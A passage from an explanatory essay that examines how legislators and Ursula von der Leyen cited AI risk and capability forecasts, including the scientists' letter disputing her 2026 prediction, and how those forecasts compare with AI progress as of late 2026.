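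None of this damages his argument much. He could have said "nearly half" and made the same case, because he went on to say that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation, and the researchers' median estimate was 5%. The comparison with aviation is a bigger problem, because engineers estimate the risk of a crash from millions of flights, whereas these researchers were guessing. Peers also did not hear that a quarter of the researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

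Other figures cited in the Lords came from individuals. Three weeks earlier, according to Parallel Parliament, Lord Fairfax had told peers that Anthropic's chief executive put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10% to 20% and Elon Musk's as up to 20%. Field mentions one researcher who puts the chance at 99% and another, Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Legislators can support almost any position by choosing which famous person to cite, while a survey at least prevents them from choosing who answers.

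### Von der Leyen's forecast for 2026

On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that officials had once thought AI would "approach human reasoning" only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. She was arguing for a budget that could respond quickly. The Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026* includes a longer extract, in which she went on to say that nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period.

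Critics spent months getting the Commission to disclose her sources. The Commission cited statements by the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI companies buy. All three companies gain if governments believe that AI is about to become far more capable.

In November 2025 scientists asked the European Commission President to withdraw her statement about AI. Seventy-three had signed the letter when the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published it, according to *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (MLex, 2025). *AI Hype is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) reported more than 200 signatories within a week. In the letter, reproduced in the blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025), the signatories call her statement "unscientific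 and inaccurate" and describe the executives' forecasts as marketing "driven by profit-motive and ideology". They wanted the Commission to examine companies' claims carefully and seek impartial evidence, according to *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* (RTÉ).

The council also feared that by repeating the companies' claims, von der Leyen might help inflate a speculative bubble and make it harder for the Commission to regulate those companies, according to The National (2025). Shrishak and Birhane pointed out that in its AI Continent plan, a strategy for building up AI in Europe, the Commission also expected the next generation of models to bring a leap in capabilities.

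Her comparison of 2050 with 2026 made expert opinion seem to have changed more than it had. In a 2016 survey, before the EU negotiated its current budget, AI researchers expected AI to be able to do every task by 2061. In the 2023 survey, the latest when she spoke, the date was 2047. That is 14 years earlier, compared with the 24-year change she described, and still two decades after 2026. Her 2026 date came from three executives and was for a vaguer milestone, since AI can "approach" human reasoning long before it can do every task.

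As of December 2026, von der Leyen's forecast looks better than the scientists' letter. AI agents have solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, which goes beyond approaching human reasoning, at least in mathematics. AI is less advanced in other work. Anthropic reported in November that its Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat a human professional on 41.3% of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Von der Leyen was right if she meant reasoning about hard problems. Her critics assumed she meant AGI, which has not arrived, although the AI Futures Project now expects the decisive step next year.

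The executives had a financial motive, but they had also seen models that outsiders had not, and this time their forecast was closer than the survey's. That doesn't make their next forecast reliable. The scientists' complaint about method still stands, because when von der Leyen spoke she had no independent way to tell an informed forecast from a sales pitch. But the scientists set an impossible standard when they faulted the executives for offering no "formal proof". Nobody can prove in advance when a technology will arrive, so governments have to write budgets without that proof.

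Von der Leyen could have argued for a flexible budget without giving a date. Such a budget makes sense whether the chance of rapid AI progress is 20% or 80%, and her remark about not knowing where innovation would lead supported it better than the forecast did. Sarma and colleagues recommend that officials in general plan this way, by preparing for several possible futures, as the British government did with its 2023 scenarios, and deciding beforehand which events should make everyone reconsider. Their examples include AI that can finish a software project of several weeks by itself and AI that does more than half of AI research. Officials could watch for both without first agreeing on whether AGI will come in 2027 or 2047.
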